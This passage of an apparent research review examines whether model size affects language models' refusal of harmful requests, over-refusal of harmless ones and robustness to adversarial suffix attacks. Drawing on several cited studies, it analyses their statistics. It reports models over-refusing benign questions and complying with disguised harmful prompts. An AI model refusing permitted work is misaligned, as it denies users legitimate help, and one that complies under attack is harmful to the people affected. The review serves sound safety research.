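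The harmful prompts produced too few unsafe answers to show whether the rate changes with model size. The counts, in order of model size, were one, zero and zero, which is compatible with a decline, no change or a small rise. A model that gives no unsafe answers to 655 prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 0.5 per cent. Testing for a trend would require more prompts on which these models sometimes fail.

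DeepSeek's two R1 models in the audit can be compared on both over-refusal and harmful compliance. From 7B to 32B, over-refusal on OR-Bench falls from 0.26 to 0.13 per cent, and harmful compliance falls from 29.7 to 15.7 per cent. Each fall has a z of about 6, so the 32B model is clearly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. But this is only one pair, and the models differ in more than size, because DeepSeek trained the 7B model from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics and the 32B model from the general version.

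With only three models and two, neither family can show what size does in general.

### Do larger models refuse harmful requests more often?

Recent studies of harmful requests disagree. Nakao and Takemoto found that larger open models committed fewer violations in the robot simulation, in a regression that also included release date and model family. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 family on newly written adversarial prompts and found that the share of unsafe responses rose from 6.2 per cent at 1B to 8.6 at 4B and 15.6 at 12B, then fell slightly to 14.5 at 27B.

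If each Gemma model had answered 300 independent prompts, the trend in unsafe responses would have a z of 3.9, and about 75 prompts each would be enough for significance at the 5 per cent level. The small improvement at the last step up in size could easily be noise. The larger model is less safe in five of the six pairs, which gives a two-sided p of 0.33 when each model counts as one observation.

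The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Many of Nakao and Takemoto's instructions are openly harmful, such as an order to push a patient out of bed. Deniz and colleagues selected prompts on which other models disagreed, and many of these disguise the request. A larger model may be better both at recognising an openly harmful order and at following a complicated, disguised request. Because the prompts were selected this way, the 8-point gap between the smallest and largest Gemma models may not carry over to ordinary use. On older fixed benchmarks, where almost every model scored near the maximum, the gap was 1.1 points.

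### Robustness to deliberate attacks

A model that refuses a plain request may comply when someone adds text designed to defeat its safeguards. *Robustness* is the ability to behave correctly despite such attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues had people try to provoke harmful output from models of only three sizes, ranging from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. According to Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the others showed no trend. *HarmBench*, a 2024 benchmark of automated attacks, found no correlation between robustness and size within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

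Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic study by size, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tests used classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because classification makes it clear when an attack has succeeded. The attacks added a short string of text to the input, either random or optimised to change the model's answer. They counted an attack only if the model had been right beforehand, which separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability.

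Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. For Pythia, the result depended on the task:

- On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest.
- On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.
- On a task about comparing the lengths of words, size seemed to make no difference.

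Qwen2.5 also gave mixed results. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers with at least three random seeds and plotted the range of results, so these patterns depend less on chance in a single fine-tuning run than most scaling curves do. However, the researchers didn't repeat the original training.

The test closest to refusal used harmful questions and the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which had received safety training. Robustness improved with every increase in size across the five models. If each model counts as one observation, the one-sided p-value for a perfect ordering of five sizes is 1/120, although these models share a developer and much of their training.

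Howe and colleagues' choice of questions probably made this improvement look smaller than it was. They attacked each model only on the questions it had refused without an attack, which were about 56 per cent of the questions for the smallest model and about 98 per cent for the 14B model. The smallest model therefore faced attacks only on the questions it was most inclined to refuse, and it was still less robust.

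Howe and colleagues attribute the steady improvement to safety training. To test this, they gave the classifiers *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from successful attacks on itself. Five rounds reduced attack success on several tasks from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become equally robust. They kept any initial lead but didn't extend it. They were also more robust when the added text appeared in a slightly different place, though models of all sizes did poorly when it came at the beginning of the input.

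Whether larger models are "easier to defend" depends on whether one counts examples or computation. In a preregistered reanalysis of the Pythia data, Canale estimated that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10 per cent grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computation (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6 times). This multiple is meaningful because computation is measured on a ratio scale, but it could differ for a target other than 10 per cent.

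These results fit those of Ganguli and colleagues. But in Howe and colleagues' study, the models with and without safety training also did different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

### Safety training as an alternative explanation

Developers decide what their models should refuse, and they can train each size differently. A difference in refusal rate between two models may therefore reflect the developer's choice rather than their size. This is a bigger problem for refusal than for most abilities, because a change of policy can affect the refusal rate much more than a change of size.

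Models of nearly equal size can refuse at very different rates. The 7B models of three successive Qwen generations refused 0.85, 2.91 and 0.80 per cent of harmless OR-Bench prompts, a range more than three times as wide as the range across sizes within Qwen2.5. Over-refusal fell from 11.1 per cent in Llama 3 8B to 3.7 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek's 32B model and Qwen2.5-32B start from the same base model, but DeepSeek's model complied with 15.7 per cent of toxic prompts and Qwen2.5-32B complied with none.

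A new version can also change one kind of refusal without changing the other. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3 per cent of the benign questions and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent. Both refused every dual-use question, so the extra refusals did not improve detection of dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues add that the refusals from Anthropic's models look like the result of a uniform policy, and that some or all may come from a filter outside the model. If they do come from a filter, the refusal rate may not depend on the model's size.

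The direction of a size effect can also reverse between model generations, as it did for sycophancy and could for refusal. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Google's larger Pro models with its smaller Flash models. Pro was significantly more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 (1.94 versus 1.71) but significantly less sycophantic in generation 3.0 (1.46 versus 1.53), so at least one of these differences must reflect something besides size.

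To separate the effect of size from that of policy, researchers would have to give base models of several sizes the same safety training. Canale did this with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but studied sycophancy, truthfulness and other behaviours rather than refusal. For a similar study of refusal, researchers would need to repeat the training several times at each size. They would also need to publish the graded response of each model to each prompt, with harmful and harmless prompts listed separately. Others could then test both orders at every cut-off and account for the models having answered the same prompts.
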